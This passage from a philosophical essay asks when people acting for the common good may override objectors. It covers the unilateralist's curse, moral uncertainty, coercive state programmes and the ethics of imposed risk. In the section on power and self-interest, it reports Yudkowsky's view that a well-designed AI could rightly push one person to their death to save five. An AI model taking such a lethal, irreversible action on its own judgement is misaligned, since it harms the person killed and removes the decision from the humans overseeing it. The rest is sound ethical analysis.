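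Some lawbreakers didn't need to persuade anyone first. Harriet Tubman led enslaved people out of Maryland in secret in the 1850s, without appealing to the majority or intending to accept the penalty. Rawls's conditions assume a nearly just society, and a society that held people as slaves was far from that, so they don't apply to her. She also didn't override anyone, because slaveholders had no claim that their refusal should count, and the people she led away wanted to go. The scientists can't use her defence, because the islanders who voted against them do have a claim that their refusal should count.

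## How far to trust one's own judgement

Someone who cares only about results still has a reason to hesitate before overriding people. She has to rely on her own estimate of the results, and the people who go ahead with a plan tend to be those who overestimate its benefits. She may also stand to gain from the plan, or be wrong about what makes a result good.

### The most optimistic estimate decides

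Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good. The other disagrees and goes ahead, cooling the whole planet. Every nation meant well, but the most optimistic one decided for all of them. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

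Their model can be applied to the invented island by supposing that several foundations have modified mosquitoes and that any of them could release the insects alone:

1. The release has a true value, V*, which nobody knows. If V* is negative, the release does more harm than good.
2. Each of N foundations makes an estimate, which equals V* plus a random error. The errors are independent of one another, and F(x) is the probability that an error is below x.
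3. Each foundation goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero.
4. If V* is negative, a foundation correctly holds back when its error is below −V*, which has probability F(−V*).
5. All N foundations hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is therefore P = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and V* = −1. Then F(1) is about 0.841, so a single foundation wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. With four foundations the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.841^4, or 50%, and with five it is 58%. The risk grows only because more foundations have a chance to make the mistake, not because any of them is selfish, careless or biased.

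Good projects don't face a similar risk. If V* = +1, all five foundations wrongly hold back only about once in 10,000 times.

Finding an ally is less reassuring than it seems. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes ten hypothetical organisations that want to protect AI systems which may have morally significant mental states. Each has a 90% chance of correctly judging whether a political campaign would help. If the campaign would do harm, there is a 65% chance that at least one organisation will wrongly think it would help. The essay also considers campaigns that need two organisations. On the same figures, the chance that at least two make this mistake is 26%.

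Bostrom and colleagues give several historical examples. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion, and he vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this started Britain's bomb project. In 1979 *The Progressive* magazine worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, hoping to weaken the secrecy around nuclear policy.

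Only Austin's release of the rabbits was clearly a mistake, and he may not have been thinking much about the common good, since he wanted something to hunt. The examples show that one person can decide for everyone, but they don't show how often such people are wrong.

### Three ways to conform

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for people who are acting for the common good when any one of them could start or stop a project alone. Under this principle, each person should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. The paper describes three ways to achieve this.

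The foundations could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This is the best option when it works, but it takes time, and the foundations may not know who else could act. Sharing information may also be the dangerous act, as it would be for scientists who had accidentally made an airborne form of HIV and were deciding whether to publish. And people who have heard all the same arguments may still disagree.

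A foundation that can't consult anyone can adjust its own estimate. Its decision matters only if no other foundation goes ahead. If none of the others would, they probably think the release is harmful, which is evidence that this foundation has overestimated the release's value. Careful bidders at auctions lower their bids for the same reason.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious to be when the true values of projects also follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A lone foundation should act on any estimate above zero. If there are two, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and if there are four, only on one above 1. For a release with a true value of −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 reduces the chance that any of the four wrongly goes ahead from 50% to 9%. But it also increases the chance that all four miss a release worth +1 from less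 than 0.1% to about 6%. In this model, a high enough estimate still justifies going ahead despite the curse.

This kind of reasoning can undermine itself, as *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* explains. If every scientist with a dangerous paper stays silent whatever she thinks of it, she can no longer learn anything from the others' silence, and she has reason to trust her own impression again. One stable solution is for each scientist who favours publishing to do so with a certain probability. Suppose there are 15 scientists, each right 75% of the time, with good and harmful papers equally common and both kinds of mistake equally bad. Each scientist who favours publishing then does so with a probability of about 15%. A harmful paper is published 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone simply follows her own impression. If the scientists decide by majority vote, it is published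 only 2% of the time.

The remaining approach is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide. People can hold a vote or obey an existing law or custom. If they can't communicate, each can choose to act only if she thinks most of the others would approve. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different sources until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines.

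Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the curse. The table compares the options for five foundations with the same errors as before.

| How the five decide | Chance that a release worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a release worth +1 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can start it | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any one can stop it | 0.01% | 58% |
| The tallest director decides | 16% | 16% |
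| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 1% |

A vote among the five would still leave out the islanders. Bostrom and colleagues accept that there may be moral reasons to include everyone whom a project affects, and that a vote limited to those able to act may be skewed. A foundation that considered modified mosquitoes a bad idea would not have bred any, so the five with mosquitoes to release are more optimistic than most.

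### When one person can stop everything

The second row of the table shows the curse in reverse. If any one of the five can block a release, the most pessimistic estimate decides, and a good release is blocked 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where each of five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may be honest mistakes about the common good.

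Suppose each of the 10,000 islanders could veto the release, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking a good release for a harmful one. The chance that at least one of them would veto a good release would be above 99.99%. The principle of conformity therefore also requires objectors to be less willing to block a project merely because they predict that it will do harm overall.

But many people who refuse are not making a prediction about the common good. An islander who won't accept a risk to her life may have a claim like that of a patient who refuses an operation, though a weaker one. The curse gives planners a reason to doubt a lone objector's forecast, but it gives them no reason to dismiss this kind of claim.

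### Shared mistakes and timid groups

The model assumes that people make their mistakes independently, but they often rely on the same sources. A reader commenting on a critical essay about the curse imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from one guru, so that what looks like overwhelming support is one person's judgement repeated.

Suppose half the variance in the five foundations' errors comes from a flawed study they all used. For a release worth −1, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead falls from 58% to about 41%, but the chance that a majority wrongly approves it rises from 3% to about 11%. If they share all their errors, both figures are 16%, the same as for a single foundation. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make deferring to the group less useful.

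Groups may also be biased against action. If each foundation underestimates projects by 1 on average, a release worth +1 will look good to each only half the time, and a majority will reject it half the time. If any foundation can go ahead alone, all five will reject that release only 3% of the time, while a release worth −1 will go ahead 11% of the time. When a group is this biased against action, letting members act alone does more good than harm.

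History may contain many such groups. Bostrom and colleagues concede that people who defied their contemporaries seem to have brought about much of what we now call progress, so it is unclear whether the principle would have helped if everyone had followed it. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most others with access presumably opposed a leak, so conforming would have kept him quiet, unless he had also counted the public's opinions. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, acknowledges that the principle might also have required Galileo to obey the Church.

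They reply that the successes may be more memorable than the failures. Even if acting alone has done good on balance, this may be because the curse offset an older habit of deferring too much. If that habit is still strong, removing only the curse could make things worse. This is a large concession, because nobody can then apply the principle without first judging whether a particular group is too bold or too timid.

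Hornbein (2020) argues in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that most groups are still too timid, because people conform by reflex, stay loyal to their friends, and punish dissenters with anything from prison to a missed promotion. He lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands. He concludes that people who want to stop a project should point to specific harms instead of a general rule of thumb.

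He is right that the curse doesn't show that any particular project is harmful. But his examples give planners only limited support, because neither Schindler nor Semmelweis imposed a large and permanent risk on people who had a claim to refuse it. Schindler defied a murderous government, and its wish to kill people gave it no claim against him. Semmelweis's doctors could stop washing their hands the next day.

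Armstrong (2016) takes a more moderate view in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. He accepts the argument but thinks institutions often manage the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for further testing, because later stages exist to catch such dangers. Similarly, society gains from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people consider worthless, even though most of those ideas fail.

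Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such protections are missing, as with small risks of a huge disaster, weak regulation, and new technologies that nobody has learned to regulate. When companies put lead in petrol in the 1920s, for example, governments weren't equipped to control the pollution. He thinks future artificial intelligence combines all three problems. The mosquitoes are also a new technology, and no later stage of testing can catch a mistake once they are released. A foundation considering their release therefore has more reason to distrust its own estimate than a chemist proposing a drug trial.

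### Power and self-interest

The errors considered so far have been random, but planners may also make errors that favour themselves. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, argues that people evolved to do this. A revolutionary sincerely believes that he is seizing power for the good of the tribe, then uses it for himself, as his successful ancestors did. His feeling that it would be right to take power is therefore weak evidence that doing so would benefit anyone else.

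Suppose that one in ten plans to take control for the common good would do good, and the rest would do harm. The planners are convinced they are right in all of the good cases and half of the harmful ones. Then only 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45) = 18% of convinced planners are right. Their conviction raises the chance that a plan is good from 10% to 18%, which is not nearly enough to act on.

Yudkowsky recommends a flat rule against cheating to gain power, even for the good of the tribe. He words the rule to apply even when seizing power really would help, because a would-be ruler will always insist that it would in his case. The rule is still meant to produce good results, so his position is close to two-level consequentialism.

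Yudkowsky also considers someone who could save five people by pushing one in front of a train. A person who distrusts her own judgement could reply that she can never be as certain of the facts as the example requires. He admits that this reply seems to evade the question, since we may have to make such choices in real life. Every legal system, for instance, jails some innocent people to catch the guilty. He would accept that a well-designed AI without the human bias could rightly push the person. A reader of the essay asks whether powerful people are more corrupt than everyone else, and whether competition between AI systems might produce the same tendency in them.

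The essay offers little evidence for its evolutionary story, but the case for caution doesn't depend on that story. People are often too generous towards their own ideas, as *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out, and this makes the most optimistic estimate even less reliable. The worry is greatest when an override brings the planner power, money or fame, and much weaker when a nurse holds down a confused patient and gains nothing from it.

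People may also trust themselves too much compared with their rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which a developer believes that its own system would be safer than its rival's. If both developers believe this, at least one of them is wrong. The worse a developer thinks a catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to hurry, even if its own safety research is inadequate. The paper treats this as a version of the unilateralist's curse, although the developer acts out of fear of a rival rather than optimism about the project.

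Distrust of one's own motives can support an absolute ban on a particular kind of act, such as seizing power by fraud, but not a ban on all action. Yudkowsky imagines beings with the opposite bias, who exaggerate the harm they do to others whenever they benefit themselves. Without a rule telling them to look after themselves, they would stop breathing for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. Inaction can also be self-serving. An official who blocks the release may be protecting the island's trade in mosquito nets, and a rule that always favoured inaction would leave his bias unchecked.

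### Doubt about morality itself

A planner can get all the facts right and still have the wrong moral theory. Suppose a scientist on the island thinks the consequentialist answer is probably correct, but isn't sure. If she acted only on the theory she found most likely, she would ignore a rights-based theory even if she gave it a 49% chance, however serious a wrong the release would be under that theory.

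William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that we should treat moral doubt more like doubt about facts. Where we can compare moral theories, they say, we should consider how good or bad an act would be under each theory and weight that by how likely the theory is to be true.

In version B of the island case, the release saves 95 residents and kills two objectors, on average. For a consequentialist who counts only lives, that is a gain of 93. If a rights-based theory has a threshold of 1,000, and each killing counts as heavily as 1,000 deaths, the release is as bad as losing 2,000 − 95 = 1,905 lives. The scientist should then hold back if she gives the rights-based theory more than about a 5% chance of being true. With a threshold of 100, the release is only as bad as losing 105 lives, and she should hold back if she gives the theory more than about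 a 47% chance.

So a planner who is fairly confident of consequentialism may still have to respect a refusal. The calculation measures both theories in lives, but they may not share a unit. If one theory treats killing an innocent person as infinitely bad, even a one-in-a-million chance that it is true would be enough to rule out the killing. Another theory might treat letting the neighbours die as infinitely bad, and then the calculation would give no answer. Any usable version has to limit the influence of extreme but unlikely theories.

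The case for holding back under moral doubt is clearest when overriding opposition might be a grave wrong and holding back would be permissible on every plausible moral theory. But moral doubt can't rule out every override, because holding back may also be wrong, as Frowe's view of lesser-evil justifications implies.

She can also look for a course of action that several theories support. Bostrom and colleagues note that their norms of deference don't depend on one moral theory. A rule consequentialist could accept them as genuine moral principles, while supporters of many other theories could use them as guides to doing good. The scientist could have independent reviewers check the plan and let an assembly decide on it. Consequentialists can value this because it catches mistakes, and people who give the procedural answer because it leaves the decision to a body entitled to make it. The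 theories will agree less as the delay grows and more people die.

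## What history and surveys show about outcomes imposed on opponents

A planner who doubts her own judgement can look at what happened when other confident people overrode opposition. Nobody has a complete list of the plans governments have imposed on unwilling people, so nobody knows what share succeeded. Writers keep returning to a few with memorable outcomes. A planner can't estimate her odds from those cases, but they can help her understand why some plans failed and others worked.

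### India's sterilisation drive

Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, ruled under a state of emergency from June 1975 to March 1977. She jailed opponents, censored the press and tried to lower the birth rate. *Getting family planning and population back on track* quotes her health minister, Karan Singh, who argued in 1976 that waiting for education and economic growth to make families smaller was "not a practical solution", because the growing population was itself holding back the economy. He called for a "direct assault" on the problem and told the states they could make sterilisation compulsory.

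According to *Sterilization regret in India*, doctors sterilised about 8 million people during the emergency, mostly men and mostly by force. Officials had quotas to fill and could withhold pay, rations or permits from people who refused. Nobody can divide the total neatly into willing and unwilling patients. The government had paid people to have the operation since 1959, and *Contraceptive sterilisation* describes the emergency as the peak of many years of growing pressure that often blurred the line between voluntary and involuntary operations.

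The drive caused serious unrest, and voters removed Gandhi in March 1977. *Getting family planning and population back on track* attributes her defeat to the coercion, though voters also had reason to punish her for the arrests and censorship. Her successors adopted a milder "family welfare" policy, but men avoided vasectomies. Men had 74% of sterilisations in 1970, according to *Sterilization incentives and associated regret among ever married women in India*. In 2014–15 they had about 100,000 out of more than 4 million. *Down But Not Out* suggests that the coercion of the 1970s may still be putting men off. The coercion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since clinics can also sterilise women as outpatients.

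If it is part of the explanation, some of the harm fell on women who had no part in the original dispute. *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care* describes a team in the state of Chhattisgarh that sterilised 83 women in an hour and a half at an abandoned hospital in November 2014, and 54 more at nearby sites two days later. At least 13 women died. A count of the emergency's victims would leave out these women, and it is hard to say whether they should be included.

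Even if Singh was right that population growth was holding India back, he compared compulsion only with waiting. *Getting family planning and population back on track* shares his worry about population but condemns the coercion. It argues that Gandhi overlooked the option of respecting women and removing the barriers that kept them from using contraception. Indian women had about five children each in the early 1970s. By 2019–21 the average was 2.0, according to the National Family Health Survey, though no government had repeated the drive. This doesn't prove that a voluntary programme would have worked quickly in 1976, because India also became much richer and better educated, and Singh thought the country couldn't wait for that.

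### Tanzania's villages

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, wanted the country's scattered farmers to live in villages, where they would share some of the farming and the government could give them schools, clinics and clean water. At first joining was voluntary, and Nyerere said leaders should persuade people, not force them, but most farmers stayed where they were. In 1973 he made the move compulsory, and the government aimed to have the whole rural population in villages by 1976.

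In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott estimates that at least five million people moved under the scheme. Officials burned or pulled down houses so that families could not return. They put many villages along main roads, where the government could easily reach them but farmers had a long walk to their fields. Harvests fell, and the country had to import large amounts of food. Drought struck in the same years, so the villages were not the only cause.

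Scott thinks the worst state schemes happen when four conditions are present together. Officials simplify a society so that they can see and measure it from the capital. They are certain that science and planning can redesign how people live. The state is strong enough to force the design on people, and the people are too weak to resist it. He thinks these schemes fail because farms and towns depend on practical knowledge that nobody has written down. A farmer might know which corner of her land stays damp in a dry year, and plant there. An official drawing a straight row of houses wouldn't know this, and he would have little reason to ask her because he could order her to move.

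So planners who use force openly can miss the same warnings as planners who act in secret. Scott also thinks Tanzania's scheme did less damage than it might have because the state was fairly weak and reluctant to be brutal, and because farmers complied slowly or left. But he chose his examples because they failed, so they are better evidence for his account of why coercive schemes fail than for any claim about how often they do.

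### The end of smallpox in South Asia

The campaign against smallpox in South Asia also used force, and it reached its goal. According to *Smallpox* (Small, 2011), the disease killed more than half a billion people in the past century. In large cities it infected almost every child and killed 30% of them. By the early 1970s national governments and the World Health Organization (WHO) relied on "search and containment". Workers looked for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated everyone nearby, so a household that refused could allow the disease to spread. South Asia's last natural case occurred in Bangladesh in October 1975, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

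Lawrence Brilliant, an American doctor who worked on the campaign in India, described a night when vaccinators and police broke into the home of Mohan Singh, who had refused vaccination, and pinned him down while he fought them. Singh told them that only God could decide who fell ill, and that it was his duty to resist. Once they had vaccinated his family, he offered them food, because they too had done what they thought was their duty.

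*The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication* describes such force as the exception. But unpublished letters suggest that WHO staff planned it carefully with politicians, soldiers and police, and almost everyone involved played this down afterwards. A count based on their public accounts would therefore probably miss many of the people they forced. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, however, reports that communities generally strongly supported the programme, despite many stories of resistance. Some of the frustration was understandable, since vaccinators in Bangladesh arrived during a cholera epidemic and could do nothing about it.

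This campaign and Tanzania's both used force, but they differed in other ways. The smallpox campaign needed only to vaccinate each person, with a vaccine that worked the same way in every village, and did not try to change the rest of their lives. *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication* describes different plans for different places, which workers adjusted through constant negotiation. Searchers also depended on villagers to tell them who was sick.

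The justification for force was also stronger, because an unvaccinated person could infect his neighbours. Mill's harm principle could allow vaccinating Mohan Singh by force, but hardly sterilising him. Still, the half billion deaths from smallpox don't measure how much good the force did. If patient persuasion would have ended the disease six months later, force saved only the people who would have died in those six months, and nobody knows how long persuasion would have taken. The historian Paul Greenough, who documented the coercion in 1995, warned that it could leave resentment and make people more hostile to the next vaccination campaign.

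### Loving v. Virginia

People who favor overriding public opinion often note that the public was once wrong about interracial marriage. In 1958 Mildred Jeter, a Black woman, and Richard Loving, a white man, married in Washington, D.C., and went home to Virginia, where such marriages were a crime. A judge sentenced them to a year in jail but suspended the sentence on condition that they leave the state and not return together for 25 years. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) the United States Supreme Court unanimously struck down Virginia's ban, and 15 other states could no longer enforce theirs.

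Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports that only 4% of Americans approved of marriages between Black and white people in 1958, 20% did in 1968, the year after the decision, and 94% did in 2021. More people disapproved than approved until 1983, according to Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages*, and approval didn't reach a majority until 1997, when it was 64%. With disapproval so widespread at the time of the decision, many people probably supported the bans. These polls don't measure that support, though, since someone could disapprove of a marriage without wanting to jail the couple.

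Virginia overrode the Lovings by using the police and the courts to stop them from living as they had both chosen. The Supreme Court's decision did not override the white Virginians who disapproved, because they had no claim over whom the couple married, just as Nozick's four suitors had no claim over the woman's choice. Virginia's legislature had passed the ban in 1924, when poll taxes and other rules kept most Black Virginians from voting. The opposition in the polls was also mainly white. In 1968, Gallup found that 17% of white adults approved of interracial marriage, compared with 56% of non-white adults.

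Nine judges took a decision away from Virginia's voters, who had a claim to make their own laws. That is a weak objection to the ruling if, as Christiano argues, a majority's authority ends where it takes away a minority's basic liberties. The Constitution also already limited what Virginia's voters could do. The judges relied on its guarantee of equal protection and on the freedom to marry, not on a prediction that the public would come to agree, so their decision would have been just as right if public approval had stayed at 20%.

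The Lovings' case is a poor precedent for most planners because the couple wanted the state to leave them alone, and their marriage took nothing from those who objected to it. Releasing mosquitoes on the island, by contrast, changes the objectors' own environment.

When a survey taken decades after a decision shows higher approval, the rise can come both from people changing their minds and from younger people replacing opponents who died. In the 1991 poll, only 27% of Americans aged 50 or over approved, compared with 64% of those under 30, so approval would have risen as the oldest people died even if nobody had changed their mind. But many people must have changed their minds too, because 91% of those over 50 approved in 2021. They had all been at least 20 in 1991, when no age group's approval was above 64%.

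### Stockholm's congestion charge

Surveys in Stockholm followed public opinion more closely, before and after the city started charging drivers to enter and leave its centre. According to Eliasson (2014), *The Stockholm congestion charges*, the city's Social Democratic mayor promised in 2002 that there would be no road tolls before the next election. Her party then needed the small Green Party's support to govern the country, and in return it agreed to the Greens' demand for a full-scale trial of the charge, which made many voters furious.

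The trial ran from January to July 2006. Drivers paid 1 to 2 euros for each crossing on weekdays, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. The charge was no longer in force by September, when 53% of the city's voters voted in favour of it. Some surrounding municipalities held their own votes, which had no legal force. Including those votes produced a majority against the charge, but only municipalities where polls already showed opposition had held them. The charge's former opponents won that year's elections, respected the city's result and brought the charge back in August 2007.

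Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compares six surveys that asked people how they would vote on the charge:

| Year | Stage | In favour, leaving out "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Before the trial | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| 2006 | During the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | After the charge returned | 65% |
| 2010 | Charge in force | 67% |
| 2011 | Charge in force | 68% |

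Most of the evidence is against the idea that drivers changed their minds because they saw the roads clear. The share of people who believed that the charge reduced congestion rose only modestly in 2006 and was back to about its 2004 level by 2010 and 2011, while support stayed high. Support more than tripled even among people who said that the charge had no effect. Self-interest doesn't explain the change either, since support also rose from 15% to 53% among the drivers who paid most often.

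People may simply have resisted change, first from free roads and then from the charge once they were used to it. Some had also feared crowded trains and technical failures, which did not happen. Eliasson prefers another explanation, which he admits is partly speculative. Few people began with a firm opinion about pricing road space, so they based one on their views about subjects they did care about, such as taxes or the environment. Before the trial, politicians argued about the charge in moral terms and opponents dwelt on the broken promise. The charge became an ordinary technical matter after the referendum gave it democratic legitimacy and the new government set the revenue aside for a road, which reassured drivers that nobody was trying to get rid of them.

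Many people didn't notice that their views had changed. In 2006, 29% of voters said they had become more positive that year, but when a 2007 survey asked about 2006, only 13% said so. If opinion shifted mainly because of habit and a calmer debate, the later support is weak evidence that the politicians were right to go ahead. Eliasson asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to defy the public because voters will be positive afterwards, and says he can't answer this from his findings.

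Stockholm's politicians have a better defence because they gave the decision back to voters. Breaking their promise still wronged people who had relied on it when they voted. But the trial was short and the city could end it, so if voters had rejected the charges, drivers would have lost little more than what they had paid over seven months.

Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, introduced a congestion charge in 2013, and 55% voted to abolish it in a referendum the following year. Börjesson's *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that politicians kept it anyway because they needed the revenue for a large package of transport projects. As in Stockholm, support had risen once the charge was in place, but it fell after politicians raised the charge in 2015 and kept falling. Even in Stockholm, support dropped from over 70% in 2013 to 60% in 2016, after the city raised the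 peak charge by 75% and extended it to a busy bypass. So later approval of an imposed policy isn't guaranteed, and politicians can lose it again.

Edinburgh's residents voted on a congestion charge before it began, and clearly rejected it. *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*, an article by the clean-transport campaign group T&E, contrasts the two cities to show the value of a trial. But Edinburgh never introduced the charge, so nobody knows whether its residents would have come to like it. Surveys of existing charges can mislead because they omit cities that rejected or scrapped theirs. Suppose 20 cities introduced a charge, and support rose to 65% in ten of them but fell to 35% in the other ten, which then scrapped it. A researcher who surveyed the remaining charges would find 65% support everywhere and might conclude that people always come to support them.

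### Whether people trust leaders who would harm some to help others

Leaders who override people may also need their cooperation later. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* reports that William Foege, who worked on smallpox in Nigeria, thought people there took part more because they trusted their leaders than because vaccinators had convinced them. In *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021), Everett, Colombatto, Crockett and their colleagues tested how a leader's moral views affect such trust. They ran an online experiment in 22 countries in late 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 23,929 participants after exclusions.

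Each participant read about leaders who took a side in a pandemic dilemma. Some dilemmas were about whether to harm some people for the sake of others, such as by giving scarce ventilators to younger patients first, reopening the economy despite the risk to vulnerable people, or making everyone carry a tracking device. The others were about impartial help, such as whether to send medicine wherever it would do the most good or keep it for the country's own citizens.

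Participants rated how much they trusted a leader, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score out of 7. In a separate task, participants voted for one of two leaders to take charge of $87.89 that 100 American donors had given to the children's charity UNICEF. The winner could keep some of the money, so voting for a leader was a sign of trust.

| View in the dilemma | Trust in a leader who supported it | Trust in a leader who opposed it | Estimated chance of voting for the supporter |
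|---|---|---|---|
| Harming some to help more | 3.35 | 4.95 | 21% |
| Helping everyone impartially | 4.51 | 3.98 | 50% |

Leaders lost far more trust by supporting harm to some people than they gained by supporting impartial help. In the vote, leaders who supported impartial help did no better than their rivals, but much better than leaders who supported harm. The voting results are less certain than the ratings. Everett and colleagues excluded nearly half of the participants for failing a comprehension check on the voting task, and one of the two statistical models they had planned in advance did not give a significant result.

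A planner will usually see herself as impartial because she counts everyone's welfare equally, while the objectors see someone willing to harm them for the sake of others. If the public agrees with the objectors, the study suggests that she will lose trust even on unrelated matters. But only the study's tracking device case closely resembles forcing something on people who refuse it, and participants judged leaders' statements without seeing how their policies turned out. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, which revisits earlier work by Everett, also disputes that people who reject harming some to help others are always trusted more.

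Trust is a poor guide to who is right. A Virginia politician would have been right to defend the Lovings in 1958, but he would probably have lost the trust of most white voters by doing so.

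## Imposing risk on people who have not agreed to it

Tanzanian officials who burned down a farmer's house knew whom they were harming, whereas the scientists on the invented island can't know beforehand which 40 people a failed release would kill. An objector has a right not to be killed, but it is less clear whether she also has a right not to be exposed to a small chance of being killed.

### Driving, and a bridge that held

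If a person's right to life forbids others to create any chance of killing her, nobody may drive through her town without her permission. But a right that forbids only killing her would allow others to put her life at any risk, as long as she survives.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, illustrates the second problem with an engineer who lets a very heavy load cross a bridge without reinforcing it first. There is a 50% chance that the bridge will collapse, but it holds. If only what actually happens matters, she acted rightly, which hardly anyone believes. The view also can't guide her decision, because she has to make it before she knows whether the bridge will hold.

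An obvious compromise, that small enough risks don't infringe anyone's rights, requires a limit that theories of rights may be unable to supply. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* contrasts driving with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian, which seems plainly wrong, with driving when the chance is 1 in a billion. Robert Nozick, whom Stockholm University describes as the first to discuss risk within a theory of moral rights, doubted that rights theorists could say where between these the limit lies. They think that stealing even a pin violates its owner's rights, so they set no minimum size for certain harms, and he saw no basis for setting a minimum probability instead. Hansson agrees, and concludes that any such limit would have to come from outside the theory.

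Nozick considered three policies towards a risky act: forbid it, allow it if the agent compensates anyone he harms, or allow it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk. He also thought that people who ban an ordinary activity for their own safety must make up for the disadvantage the ban causes. If they forbid an epileptic to drive, they owe him help in getting about. This principle is fair to the epileptic, but it leaves open which risks people may ban.

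Philosophers also disagree about whether imposing a risk wrongs people who are never harmed. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, sets out an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry about workers who breathe a toxin that makes a quarter of them ill. Each worker either has the traits that make the toxin dangerous to him or doesn't. The 25% reflects our ignorance about which workers have them, so Perry denies that the risk is itself a harm. But he thinks imposing it can infringe a worker's rights, because people have an interest in the security of their health as well as in their health itself.

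Steigleder defends a right not to be exposed by others to serious risks without sufficient reason. He balances it against everyone's right to do some things that are risky for others. Generally banning some risks would take away too much freedom, while generally permitting others would leave people too little safety. Driving seems to be a risk of the first kind and releasing mosquitoes one of the second, since nobody needs to release new organisms to lead an ordinary life. The scientists therefore have to justify the risk even if nobody dies.

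### Why absolute prohibitions break down

The problem is harder for someone who thinks that no benefit can ever justify infringing certain rights. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) gives the example of an absolute rule against punishing the innocent. A jury can almost never be certain that a defendant is guilty, so if the rule forbids any chance of punishing an innocent person, courts can convict almost nobody. But if it applies only when the jury is certain that the defendant is innocent, it will hardly ever apply.

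Another difficulty is that a limit on the chance of a mistake can permit two acts separately but forbid doing both. Suppose the limit is 1%. Two unrelated acts that each have a 0.9% chance of wronging someone would each be permissible, but doing both would carry a risk of about 1.8% and break the rule. Risk also accumulates across court cases. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was 0.001%, a million convictions would punish about ten innocent people.

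Defenders of the rule could apply the limit to the risk each individual bears, instead of to the sum of everyone's risks. Huemer replies with the case of a soldier who can end a war and save many more lives than he takes. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can program a computer to pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million civilians. If the limit is 10% for each person, the rule forbids shooting the man but may allow the missile, because no civilian has more than a 10% chance of living in the chosen city.

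Other absolutists forbid only intentional harm to innocent people, because they think we can be sure of our own intentions. But an executioner who intends to kill a prisoner may be unsure whether the prisoner is innocent, so this view has the same problem.

Huemer recommends giving up the absolute prohibition. If the certainty of killing someone counts against an act with weight *W*, a probability *p* of killing her should count against it with weight *p* × *W*. The earlier threshold calculations for the island assumed this. If a killing must save 1,000 lives to be justified, then exposing one objector in version B to a 1 in 1,500 risk requires a benefit of two thirds of a life (1,000/1,500).

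This avoids the absurdity about the missile, but it treats a risk spread over thousands of people the same as one that falls almost entirely on one person. Hansson thinks the difference can matter, and gives the example of a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending in the repairman causes 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas causes ten, but Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him in. Nine extra expected deaths seem to me too many to accept for the repairman's sake. If the gas would cause only one expected death, many people would probably agree with Hansson, so the way a risk is spread seems to matter, though less than he suggests.

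### Why asking everyone does not work

Requiring everyone's consent to every risk would avoid these calculations, but Hansson points out that it would also create a "society of stalemates", in which you could forbid me to drive in your town and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal. He doesn't think asking what people would hypothetically consent to solves the problem either, because reasonable people follow different rules about which gambles to accept, and nobody has shown that they would agree on a single rule.

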